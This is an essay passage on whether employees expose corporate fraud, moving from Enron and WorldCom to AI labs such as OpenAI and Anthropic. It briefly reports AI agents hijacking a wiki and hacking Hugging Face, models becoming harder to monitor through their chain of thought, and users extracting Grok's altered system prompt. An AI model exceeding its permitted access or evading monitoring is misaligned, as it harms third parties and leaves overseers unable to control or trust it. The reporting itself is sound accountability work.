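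Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, discovered the accounting trick within about two months of starting work for Fastow in June 2001. She was a certified accountant who had spent eight years at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. While reviewing assets that Enron might sell, she noticed that losses the Raptors were meant to absorb were coming back to Enron. By then the Raptors owed the company more than $700 million. She told the U.S. House of Representatives that this was common knowledge, and that colleagues explained it to her "with no concern in their voice". Most assumed that some accounting rule allowed it. When she raised her concerns with one of Enron's lawyers, he asked how she could be right when Andersen and the law firm Vinson & Elkins had approved the deals.

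Watkins thought she would lose her job if she confronted Fastow or the chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling. When Skilling resigned on 14 August 2001, she wrote anonymously to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, and met him eight days later. Lay promised to investigate, and the company gave the work to Vinson & Elkins, although Watkins had asked it not to use a firm that had worked on the deals. The lawyers agreed not to second-guess the accounting she had complained about. Meanwhile, Fastow tried to have her fired.

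The public learned of Watkins's memos only in January 2002, when the congressional committee released them, about six weeks after Enron filed for bankruptcy. The *Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition had questioned Enron's profits in September 2000, eleven months before Watkins wrote to Lay. *Internet Appendix for "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?"* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) supports its choice of the newspaper as the whistleblower with testimony from James Chanos, a short seller. Chanos said he became interested in Enron when a friend pointed out the article in October 2000. Other short sellers and national publications then took a closer look.

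The newspaper did not expose the whole fraud either. Its article covered how energy traders estimated future profits on long-term contracts, not the Raptors or Fastow's earnings. According to Poynter (2002), Jonathan Weil, who wrote the article, said that "all sorts of people" had been first and that he had covered one element. Weil is still the better choice for a study of how frauds reach the public. Watkins belongs in a count of employees who recognised misconduct and objected inside the company, but her objection was of no use to anyone judging Enron from outside in September 2001.

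Stock option backdating was also visible to many people, but it went on at many companies at once. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so she is supposed to profit only if the share price rises after that day. Suppose the shares trade at $50 today but traded at $30 last month. If the company pretends it granted the options last month, an executive with 100,000 of them starts with a hidden gain of $2 million.

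The deception needed little more than false paperwork, and anyone who knew both dates could discover it. Lie (2025), in *Twenty years ago, my research exposed one of the biggest corporate scandals*, writes that the practice involved thousands of participants and went unnoticed for at least a decade. The scandal eventually implicated more than 100 listed companies. Some directors seem to have carried the idea from one board to another. Lie suspects that auditors saw isolated traces, but nobody connected them.

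Backdating stock options could be legal if a company disclosed it and handled the accounting and tax properly, so the people who processed the forms could probably see it as routine more easily. Thousands of people took part, but to recognise a fraud they had to ask what the company had told its shareholders and the tax authorities.

Erik Lie, a finance professor, discovered the backdating from outside the companies. He noticed in many companies' public records that option grants coincided with recent dips in the share price far too often to be chance. A company could not keep picking the low points without hindsight. He published his research in 2005, and the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal* then investigated particular companies.

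### WorldCom, where many knew it was wrong

Employees' ignorance of the fraud explains much of the silence in these cases, but less of it at the US telephone company WorldCom. Between 1999 and early 2002, WorldCom made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) presents the findings of an inquiry by new board members. It concluded that most employees didn't know about the fraud, but that many people in the finance and accounting departments, in several groups and locations, knew or suspected.

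WorldCom's fraud spread over time. At first the company hid some of its costs by drawing on reserves it had set aside to pay bills. By the end of 2000 those reserves were nearly exhausted, so the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had staff record routine fees for using other companies' lines as long-term investments. This kept the fees out of the current quarter's expenses. In the second quarter of 2001, for instance, it turned a $401 million loss into a reported profit of $159 million.

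An accounting group in Mississippi entered the false investments, but a group in Texas also had to add them by hand to its database of the company's property, and another group that tracked capital spending had to adjust its reports. Employees were sharing their worries with one another by the second quarter of 2001. By the fourth quarter, some were balking at making the entries and thinking about new jobs.

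WorldCom's leaders restricted information much as those at Theranos did. They stopped one revealing report and limited access to the accounting system. If an employee asked about a strange adjustment in her unit, leaders could answer that it made sense for the company as a whole. Many staff also trusted Sullivan, who had won an award from *CFO Magazine*, and assumed he had found a loophole.

Others knew it was wrong but were afraid. A senior employee at one subsidiary refused to make an entry reducing costs without supporting evidence, and David Myers, the company's controller, threatened to fly in and make it himself. In 2000, staff in Britain told Andersen, which also audited WorldCom, that US managers had ordered the release of $33.6 million of reserves that the staff thought the company needed. Andersen's American office accepted the managers' explanation. The inquiry learned of only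 two employees who had complained to human resources about accounting ethics, and both left shortly afterwards.

In late May 2002 Troy Normand, an accountant, told colleagues that he was leaving because the entries made him uncomfortable. Six people, including Normand and Myers, then met to discuss it, and all seemed to share his discomfort. None of them told the company's lawyers, its internal auditors or the board's audit committee. Myers reportedly said that Sullivan already planned to fix the problem in a restructuring that quarter. Everyone at the meeting could see that the others knew and were also keeping quiet.

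Cynthia Cooper, the vice president of internal audit, and her team were the ones who spoke up. They had missed a chance to uncover the fraud in late 2001, when they received a chart attributing $2.3 billion of capital spending, about a third of the company's total, to "Corporate". One auditor asked what the money was for. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he got, but the final version of the chart left out most of the sum, with a footnote explaining the omission. The audit was about operations, and the team was wary of prying into the affairs of Sullivan, to whom it partly reported.

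In May 2002 Cooper's team brought forward a follow-up audit and widened it to include accounting. Two managers the auditors questioned knew much more than they revealed, and Sullivan asked for a delay. Then an auditor named Gene Morse got access to the computerised journal and quickly found the entries because the sums were huge and round. Robert Pierson, a manager in another department, had already spotted them while working on a different project, within minutes of getting full access to the accounts, but he didn't know the accounting was improper. On 17 June, Myers admitted to the auditors that he could not justify the entries, and WorldCom announced the fraud eight days later.

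Cooper had a better chance of succeeding than the accountants who had been worrying for a year. She could demand records and explanations, and she could take what she found to the audit committee, which acted within days. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had also resigned in April, and a new outside auditor had replaced Andersen. Her success is a good reason to give capable people a mandate to investigate, but it is weak evidence that ordinary colleagues will speak up without one.

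Even so, Dyck and colleagues credit the SEC with exposing WorldCom. The SEC had opened a wide-ranging inquiry in March 2002, after the company lent Ebbers $366 million, and they say that Cooper produced her evidence under that pressure. This seems ungenerous to her, because the press report they quote describes questions about the loan, sales commissions, revenue and acquisitions, not the line costs that her team uncovered. Beresford and colleagues heard conflicting accounts of why the team brought the audit forward, and the SEC's letter was only one possible reason. Crediting Cooper instead would raise the employees' total only from 26 to 27 of the 216 cases.

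### How many potential witnesses each kind of fraud leaves

The table separates the parts of each scandal, since one company can commit more than one kind of fraud.

| Kind of fraud | Examples | Who could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of people can run it | FTX's use of deposits; Wirecard's missing cash; Fastow's hidden earnings | Those running it, and anyone who came across the records |
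| Leaders divide it into innocent-looking parts | Theranos; parts of WorldCom | The few whose jobs let them compare the parts |
| Many people see it and treat it as normal | Enron's Raptors; backdating | Potentially hundreds or thousands, but only those who questioned the usual explanation |

If only a handful of people run a fraud, the other employees are not witnesses to it. The few who know are also probably less likely to speak up than the 10% assumed in the earlier examples, since they are usually guilty themselves and may go to prison if they confess.

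When a fraud is divided into parts, the chance of catching it depends on how many people can see more than one part. Morse and Pierson found WorldCom's false entries almost as soon as they had full access to the accounts. One auditor who can open every team's records may therefore be more likely to uncover such a fraud than a hundred employees who can open only their own team's.

When many people in a company treat a practice as normal, plenty of them have access to the facts but perhaps very few recognise it as wrong. At Enron, many of them relied on the same assurance that the auditors and lawyers had approved the deals. A sceptical newcomer with the right training can be the first to see that such a practice is wrong, as Watkins nearly was.

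The WorldCom case spans these categories. A few executives directed the fraud and divided the work, but over time it involved dozens of routine records and the people who kept them. Many of these people saw the evidence and recognized that something was wrong, but the public heard nothing from them. Having more potential witnesses makes exposure more likely only if at least some of them have a real chance of speaking.

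### The bias in looking only at exposed frauds

All six frauds were exposed, so they are a poor sample of fraud in general. If employees sometimes speak up, frauds with many witnesses should be exposed more often than frauds with few. Suppose half of all frauds have five witnesses and half have fifty, each witness has an independent 10% chance of speaking up, and nobody else can expose a fraud. About 70% of the exposed frauds would then have fifty witnesses, while 99% of the hidden ones would have only five. The frauds that remain hidden may be more like FTX than WorldCom.

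Official inquiries also have trouble counting who knew. Beresford and colleagues could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or Myers, and witnesses to any fraud have good reasons to play down what they understood at the time. Hindsight, though, inflates the count, because once everyone knows what a strange ledger entry meant, it's easy to overestimate how clear it was to the employee who typed it.

Financial shortfalls helped expose several of these frauds. FTX could not repay its customers, Wirecard could not produce the cash it claimed to have, and Enron had to report losses that the Raptors could no longer absorb. A deception that causes no shortfall, such as hiding a worrying safety result, could last much longer.

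Backdating did not bankrupt the companies that practised it, and even careful researchers can easily miss such a practice. Dyck and colleagues included no backdating cases among their 216 frauds, because the lawsuits came after they had assembled the sample. In their data, a company that had falsified its option grants for years would have appeared free of fraud unless it had also committed some other kind. Lie could find the pattern statistically only because companies had published the dates of their grants. Without those records, exposure would have depended on the thousands of people who had already kept quiet for a decade.

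## What AI lab employees can and cannot see

Staff at an AI lab, like the staff of Theranos or WorldCom, can expose only what their work lets them see. The table lists the main kinds of misconduct a lab's leaders could commit, who would have access to evidence of each, and a case that shows who was in a position to know. Some of the cases are disputed, and some may not have been misconduct.

| Misconduct | Who would have access | Case |
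|---|---|---|
| Rushing or skipping safety tests | The testers and whoever approves the release | A disputed claim about GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing |
| Understating risks or hiding incidents | Safety and security staff, sometimes the whole company | OpenAI's 2023 security breach |
| Breaking a public commitment | Any team that stood to benefit, and whoever controls the budget | Computing power for OpenAI's Superalignment team |
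| Misleading the board | A few executives | A former director's account of Sam Altman |
| Misleading investors or regulators | Finance, legal and policy staff | An SEC inquiry into OpenAI |
| Secret deals and lobbying | The negotiators and their lawyers | OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act |
| Secretly changing a model to favour its leaders | Anyone who can read its instructions or training data | An instruction in xAI's Grok |

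Most of these cases involve OpenAI, perhaps because more has leaked from it than from its rivals, so the table is weak evidence of which lab is most honest.

To detect a deception, someone has to know both the truth and what the leaders said about it. Any employee who knows the truth can detect a public lie, but hardly anyone can detect a lie told in a private meeting with directors or regulators.

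Broken public commitments are therefore among the easier kinds of misconduct for staff to notice. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company failed to provide it. The team's members knew what OpenAI had promised and whether they had received it. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that the promise had helped recruit people and that OpenAI broke it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024). But if a company breaks a promise not to do something, such as not to train a certain kind of model, there may be no team that was owed something and would notice.

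Employees can also learn that tests were skipped, though sometimes by a company other than their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, joined other insiders in a public warning in June 2024. His only specific complaint, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, was that some OpenAI employees thought Microsoft had put an inadequately tested version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. Microsoft denied it at the time.

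Many OpenAI employees who weren't directly involved in launching ChatGPT in November 2022, including some in safety jobs, didn't realise it had launched, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. Nobody was hiding the launch, since the company considered ChatGPT a minor research preview. Employees would be much more likely to miss a quiet decision to shorten a test.

An incident may stay secret even when many employees know about it. OpenAI executives told staff about a security breach at a meeting in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, the executives kept it from the public because the attacker hadn't obtained information about customers or partners. Staff may have found that reasonable, but anyone relying on them for news of the breach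 would have waited fifteen months.

OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki, and disclosed it in 2026 only after independent researchers had revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents.

Researchers and engineers have little reason to see lobbying documents. *TIME* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman, its chief executive, was publicly calling for regulation. The magazine got the documents from the European Commission, not from an employee. Lobbying and deals involve another party, so outsiders can sometimes learn about them without employees' help.

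A secret change to a model may need the fewest people of all. In February 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. The case shows that one person could make the change, though not that Musk wanted it.

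Users found the instruction because they could get Grok to reveal the text it received before each conversation. They couldn't have found a bias this way if xAI had trained it into the model itself. Engineers might notice such a bias in the training data, but only if they had access to the relevant examples and some reason to look. If AI agents prepare the data, even fewer people need to see it.

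### How access depends on the job

Safety researchers are well placed to check what a lab says about its models. Tomek Korbak, for example, helped investigate why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He could have known if OpenAI had publicly exaggerated how well it could monitor them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". But safety staff would not normally see what their leaders tell investors.

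How a lab organises its safety work also affects how much any one researcher sees. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. If the report was right, fewer people may now see the results of all the risk assessments together.

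Engineers see code, training runs and how much computing power each project gets. Legal and finance staff see contracts, share terms and drafts of what the company will tell investors and regulators. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2024 that the SEC was looking into whether OpenAI had misled its investors, and was examining Altman's internal communications. If OpenAI had made a false statement to investors, finance staff and lawyers would have been the most likely to see both the statement and the facts that contradicted it. But a lawyer who can tell that a filing matches the safety team's summary may not know whether the tests behind the summary were sound.

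Executives can combine information from many teams. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, relaying a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that he drew on Slack messages and personnel documents. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also told the board what she had seen. An ordinary engineer might have caught Altman in one false statement but could hardly have collected evidence of a pattern. Most of the employees who signed a letter demanding his return that November had probably never seen the memos.

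Board members have the authority to ask for almost anything, but they depend heavily on the chief executive to know what to ask. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chair, replied that an outside review had found that the board did not remove Altman over concerns about product safety.

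If Toner is right, safety staff knew how the processes worked but not what Altman was telling the board, and the directors knew only what he told them, so somebody had to combine what each group knew. Aschenbrenner did take information to the board, sending directors a memo about weak security after a serious incident. By his account, which Mowshowitz summarises, human resources gave him an official warning for it.

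### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 many OpenAI employees learned of terms that their company had been imposing on people who left. Piper (2024), in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that the exit agreement had a non-disparagement clause that forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

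The lawyers and personnel staff who prepared the papers had seen these terms, and so had the people who left. Employees who stayed had little reason to read them. Fortune (2024) quoted Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, as saying he signed only to keep his vested equity. The agreement stopped him from telling anyone about it.

This made the secret unusually stable. Each departing employee learned the terms, but those who signed were no longer free to warn the next person to leave. In the earlier notation, *n* kept rising while the contract kept *p* close to zero. A current employee could honestly have said that she had never seen OpenAI silence anyone.

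Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that the paperwork and the company's messages made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. OpenAI accepted his decision, and he could later describe terms that Hilton and others had promised to keep secret.

The day after Piper's report, Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the provision threatening to do so should never have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

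Vox then published company documents that made this harder to believe. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed one set, dated 10 April 2023. These incorporation papers for the entity that held employees' equity gave OpenAI broad power to take it back. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had also signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep her equity.

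Altman's signature proves that he had access to the terms, but he may not have read them, because chief executives often sign long legal documents on their lawyers' advice. Kwon's signature is harder to excuse, because the letter stated the threat plainly. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed the problem only about a month earlier. So either some leaders knew about the threat and denied it, or they overlooked it in their own paperwork for years.

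Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor. His declaration is good evidence that at least one former insider no longer believed Altman, but weaker evidence of what Altman had read.

OpenAI changed the terms within days of the reports. It told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release most former employees from existing ones. Mowshowitz objected that saying OpenAI did not intend to enforce the old clauses was much weaker than revoking them. Even so, the company gave up its main means of keeping the terms secret soon after the public learned about them, which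 suggests that exposure mattered more than any private objections from former employees.

### Compartmentalisation

Theranos compartmentalised information so that each employee saw only part of it. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on LessWrong, describes how the same thing could happen at an AI company without anybody planning it. For example, if recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know a different one, no team has enough information to recognise the danger.

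In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 employees, if each person has an independent 20% chance of knowing each of three facts, about eight people will know all three (1,000 × 0.2^3) and be potential witnesses. If each chance is halved to 10%, only about one person will know all three.

Commenting on the post in 2025, an OpenAI researcher with the username leogao wrote that compartmentalisation was probably not a big part of the explanation, "at least not yet", because the company had not often restricted information in this way. He thought size mattered more, because as companies grow, teams stop talking to each other unless somebody works hard to keep them talking. This is why large companies so often have several teams doing the same job.

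His testimony is valuable because he worked at OpenAI, but he was explaining why so few of his colleagues worried about human extinction. Secrecy inside a lab would have little effect on that worry, since anyone can read the arguments about extinction online, but it could greatly affect whether staff knew that an executive had misled the board. His comments are therefore better evidence of how open OpenAI usually was than of whether staff would discover misconduct.

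Press reports show that OpenAI was already restricting access to some of its most important work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), relaying the *Financial Times*, described a practice called tenting, in which only approved members of a project can see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI had used tenting for o1, a model it developed in 2024. One person said, "You either had everything or nothing," but added that the company had since become better at giving people only the parts they needed.

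OpenAI imposed these restrictions because it feared that competitors and foreign governments would steal its technology, and it reportedly tightened them after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it was investing heavily in security and wasn't responding to a particular breach. An honest lab would have the same reasons to restrict access, so tenting is hardly evidence of misconduct. But it does make employees' silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because fewer of them would know if something were.

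Yet in late 2026 former employees complained that OpenAI had let staff see too much. The company kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it held much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. In August 2026 it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security.

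Both descriptions can be right, because a company can share most of its code widely and still hide a few projects. Code also shows more about how a model works than about what leaders promised a regulator. An engineer who could open every file in the main codebase might still have been unable to read a board paper.

AI tools can widen access to that second kind of information. In October 2026 US agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reported that a court filing alleges he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet its ministers. An honest employee who suspected a secret deal might have found the same documents. OpenAI has good reason to restrict such searches to stop spies, but the restriction would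 probably stop honest employees too.

Uncertainty about the rules can also limit what staff see. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak and colleagues replied that they had followed the norms of the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for that investigation as it went along.

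*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Wang's account that OpenAI said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is fairer. But colleagues who believe hers have good reason to open only what they need, and they will come across less misconduct if they do.

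### What rapid hiring does to shared knowledge

OpenAI's workforce had roughly doubled every year that leogao had been there. If a company's workforce doubles each year and nobody leaves, half the staff have been there for less than a year, and only an eighth were there three years ago. Departures make the share of long-serving staff even smaller.

Newcomers can read an old public commitment, but they may not know what leaders told staff it meant. Suppose a chief executive assures an all-staff meeting that a safety promise is binding, and three years later says the company only intended it as a guideline. At most one employee in eight could remember the original assurance. The rest would have to hear about it from a colleague, which may be less likely in a company like the one leogao describes, where recruits from Google and Amazon tend to cluster and keep the habits of their old employers.

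New staff may also do different work from earlier staff. Fortune noted in 2024 that OpenAI's newer employees often had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier ones had come from AI research or safety. A salesperson may be as honest as a safety researcher but is much less likely to know which tests a model was supposed to pass.

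## Whether employees would recognise misconduct as misconduct

An engineer who learns that her lab released a model without a promised test still has to decide whether the leaders did anything wrong. She might conclude that they broke a promise, that they found a better test, or that no reasonable person had taken the promise literally. Sherron Watkins's colleagues at Enron knew the facts about the Raptors, but most saw nothing wrong with the arrangement.

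### How hiring can filter out doubt

The 2025 LessWrong essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical company with two options. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. With Option B, the company is certain to lose 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would choose A, because the end of the world is no worse for its finances than bankruptcy. Its employees would presumably prefer B if they knew the odds.

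But suppose they don't know the odds, and people's estimates of the risk vary at random. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough to make A acceptable, all its staff will mistakenly believe that A is the right choice, even if nobody lies to them or bribes them.

Even a loose filter on who takes a job can have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true risk is 10% and 1,000 people could do the job. A quarter of them put the risk at 2%, half at 10% and a quarter at 18%, so their average estimate is correct. If the job appeals to 90% of the least worried group, 30% of the middle group and 5% of the most worried, the company gets about 388 willing recruits. Their average estimate is 5.6%, and more than half of them put the risk at 2%. A poll of these staff would make the risk look about half its true size, even though the company never asked anyone's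 opinion when hiring.

The essay lists other ways a company could drift from what its employees want. It might hire people who are shy about speaking up, promote those with convenient views, or fund safety teams according to how much they help revenue. An employee who objects may expect the company to replace her with somebody who complies, so objecting seems pointless unless her colleagues join in. Nobody has to plan this, because competition favours companies whose habits help profits. The essay describes these mechanisms to show that such drift is possible, and allows that the overall effect inside real AI companies could even be towards responsible behaviour.

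The OpenAI researcher leogao replied that selective hiring was "very real". He wrote that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that employees who care a lot about it often leave, largely because of the stress. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues didn't take extinction risk seriously. He also thought researchers found it much easier to get support for safety work if it improved the models or prevented an embarrassing failure in a current product.

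He was more doubtful about two other mechanisms. He thought many senior colleagues no longer seemed to work for money, but to achieve something great or help shape the future. That motive could bias their judgement just as money does. Apart from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case he called complicated, he knew of nobody who had even arguably lost a job for acting on fears of extinction. Most of those who left had felt sidelined. He wrote this about a year before OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, for reasons that remain in dispute.

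Staff selected in this way can still recognise some kinds of misconduct. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction can still tell that an executive has lied to the board about money. The selection matters most when leaders hide a danger, because an employee who doesn't believe in the danger won't see much to report.

### Why a fair-minded employee might excuse what she sees

Leogao also confirmed that colleagues justify their work by saying that if they didn't do it, someone else would, and that if OpenAI stopped, another company would carry on. Another commenter on the essay gave a better version of this argument, saying that a lab that stays in business can lobby for good laws and take cheap safety measures that its replacement wouldn't bother with. This may be true of some labs, but the commenter found it worrying that people at so many different AI companies believe it of their own.

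An employee who accepts this argument can excuse almost any broken promise if keeping it would have helped a worse company. She may know exactly what her leaders did and judge it regrettable but necessary.

Misconduct is also harder to recognise when it develops gradually. Accounting misconduct often begins small and snowballs, according to earlier research cited in Gao and Jia's *The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting*. Staff tend to compare this quarter's practice with last quarter's, not with the original standard. If a lab revises a safety rule five times and each revision makes it a fifth less strict, the rule ends up about a third as strict as it began, though no single revision looked drastic.

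Leaders' private explanations are persuasive partly because critics who might refute them never hear them. Most employees also have demanding jobs. Working out whether the company's position on an AI bill is honest could take weeks, and it's much easier to trust the colleagues who handle policy.

### Stock options at companies that misreported

Pay gives employees another reason to interpret events kindly. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied 663 companies that were sued over false financial reports between 1996 and 2011. It compared the stock options these companies gave ordinary employees with those at similar companies, and with their own grants in other years.

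Companies granted more stock options while they were misreporting. Grants to ordinary staff averaged 2.49% of all shares, against 1.62% at comparison companies. Fortune (2017) put the increase during the alleged misreporting at 14%, which is much smaller than the gap between those raw averages. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower accusations. Call and colleagues think managers had an incentive to use options to discourage staff from exposing them.

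The accountancy researcher Richard Sloan, in a published discussion of the paper, called the evidence intriguing but largely circumstantial, and puzzling in several respects. There are other possible explanations. *Fraudulent financial reporting and the consequences for employees* (Choi and Gipper, 2024) found that companies that commit fraud tend to expand too much and hire new staff during the fraud. New staff often receive options. Leaders who are inflating the share price may also find options a cheap way to pay people.

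Even if options suppress whistleblowing, the study can't show how. Some employees may understand the fraud and keep quiet to protect their money, while others may never let themselves conclude that it is fraud. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) points to another possibility. When companies increased ordinary employees' options, they also did more to manage their reported earnings, mainly by changing real business activities rather than accounting entries. This could mean delaying useful spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An employee who does such things to meet a target may think she is just working hard. The effect was weaker at companies that were monitored more closely.

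Many employees didn't foresee what fraud would cost them. Choi and Gipper combined US census data with SEC enforcement cases and found that staff at fraudulent companies lost about 50% of cumulative annual wages compared with similar workers elsewhere. Someone who understood the fraud would have had good reason to look for another job.

### Signs that staff sense more than they say

Some employees do leave early. Gao and Jia studied 374 cases, announced between 2007 and 2015, in which a company admitted that investors could no longer rely on its earlier accounts. They compared each company with itself in the three years before the misreporting began. They estimated departures from the share of employees' stock options that the company cancelled, because departing staff usually lose unvested options.

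That share averaged 11.5% a year before the misreporting. It rose by 1.3 percentage points during the misreporting, before the public knew about it, and was 3.4 points above the original level in the year after the announcement. Employees also began to reduce the company stock in their retirement plans before the misreporting became public.

The rise in departures before exposure was only marginally significant, and it was clearest at older companies, where staff had probably worked longer. It was no larger in severe cases, meaning those that a research database classed as fraud or the SEC investigated. Severe cases drove more people away only after exposure. So employees seem to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to tell fraud from error. The early rise was also so small that an outsider would hardly have noticed it.

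Anonymous reviews show a similar pattern. In *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, Zhou and Makridis analysed ratings that staff gave their employers on Glassdoor from 2008 to 2016. Ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations during the misconduct, and by 0.32 after it became public. The early fall came mainly from older employees, people in the state where the company had its headquarters, and those likely to be managers, who were the most likely to have had access to information about the misconduct. The later fall was stronger among employees with less education and shorter service, who may have learned about it from the news.

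*Firm Reputation Following Accounting Frauds*, another account of the research, reports that standard financial data could predict only about 4% of the misconduct cases, but adding the ratings raised this to 37%. That is impressive, but the method's value depends on how many honest companies it would also flag. If 10% of companies were guilty and the method flagged 37% of them along with 10% of the honest ones, only 29% of the flagged companies would be guilty.

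The text of employee reviews may matter as much as the ratings. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) built a measure of misconduct risk from words in Glassdoor reviews, and it predicted later violations. The words included "favoritism", "hostile", "bureaucracy" and "strict", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Good Jobs First. Reviewers who use these words are describing an unpleasant place to work, and may not realise that they are also giving evidence of misconduct.

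An outsider might therefore learn more from a lab's falling employee ratings or rising departures than from the absence of accusations against its leaders. But a deception about safety might not show up in either. False financial accounts can threaten employees' jobs and savings, and the pressure to meet false targets makes work miserable, whereas hiding one worrying safety result might not make most of the staff any less happy.

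### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's changes to its main safety policy show how employees can know about a decision well before the public and still see nothing wrong with it. The company introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting levels of dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its models became more capable before it had the safeguards ready, as GovAI describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

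Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now publish safety goals, which it called public targets rather than "hard commitments". It would also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. This was the fifth version, and Anthropic published three more by the end of May.

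Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

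In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave a more revealing reason for the change. If Anthropic had concluded that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required a pause that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

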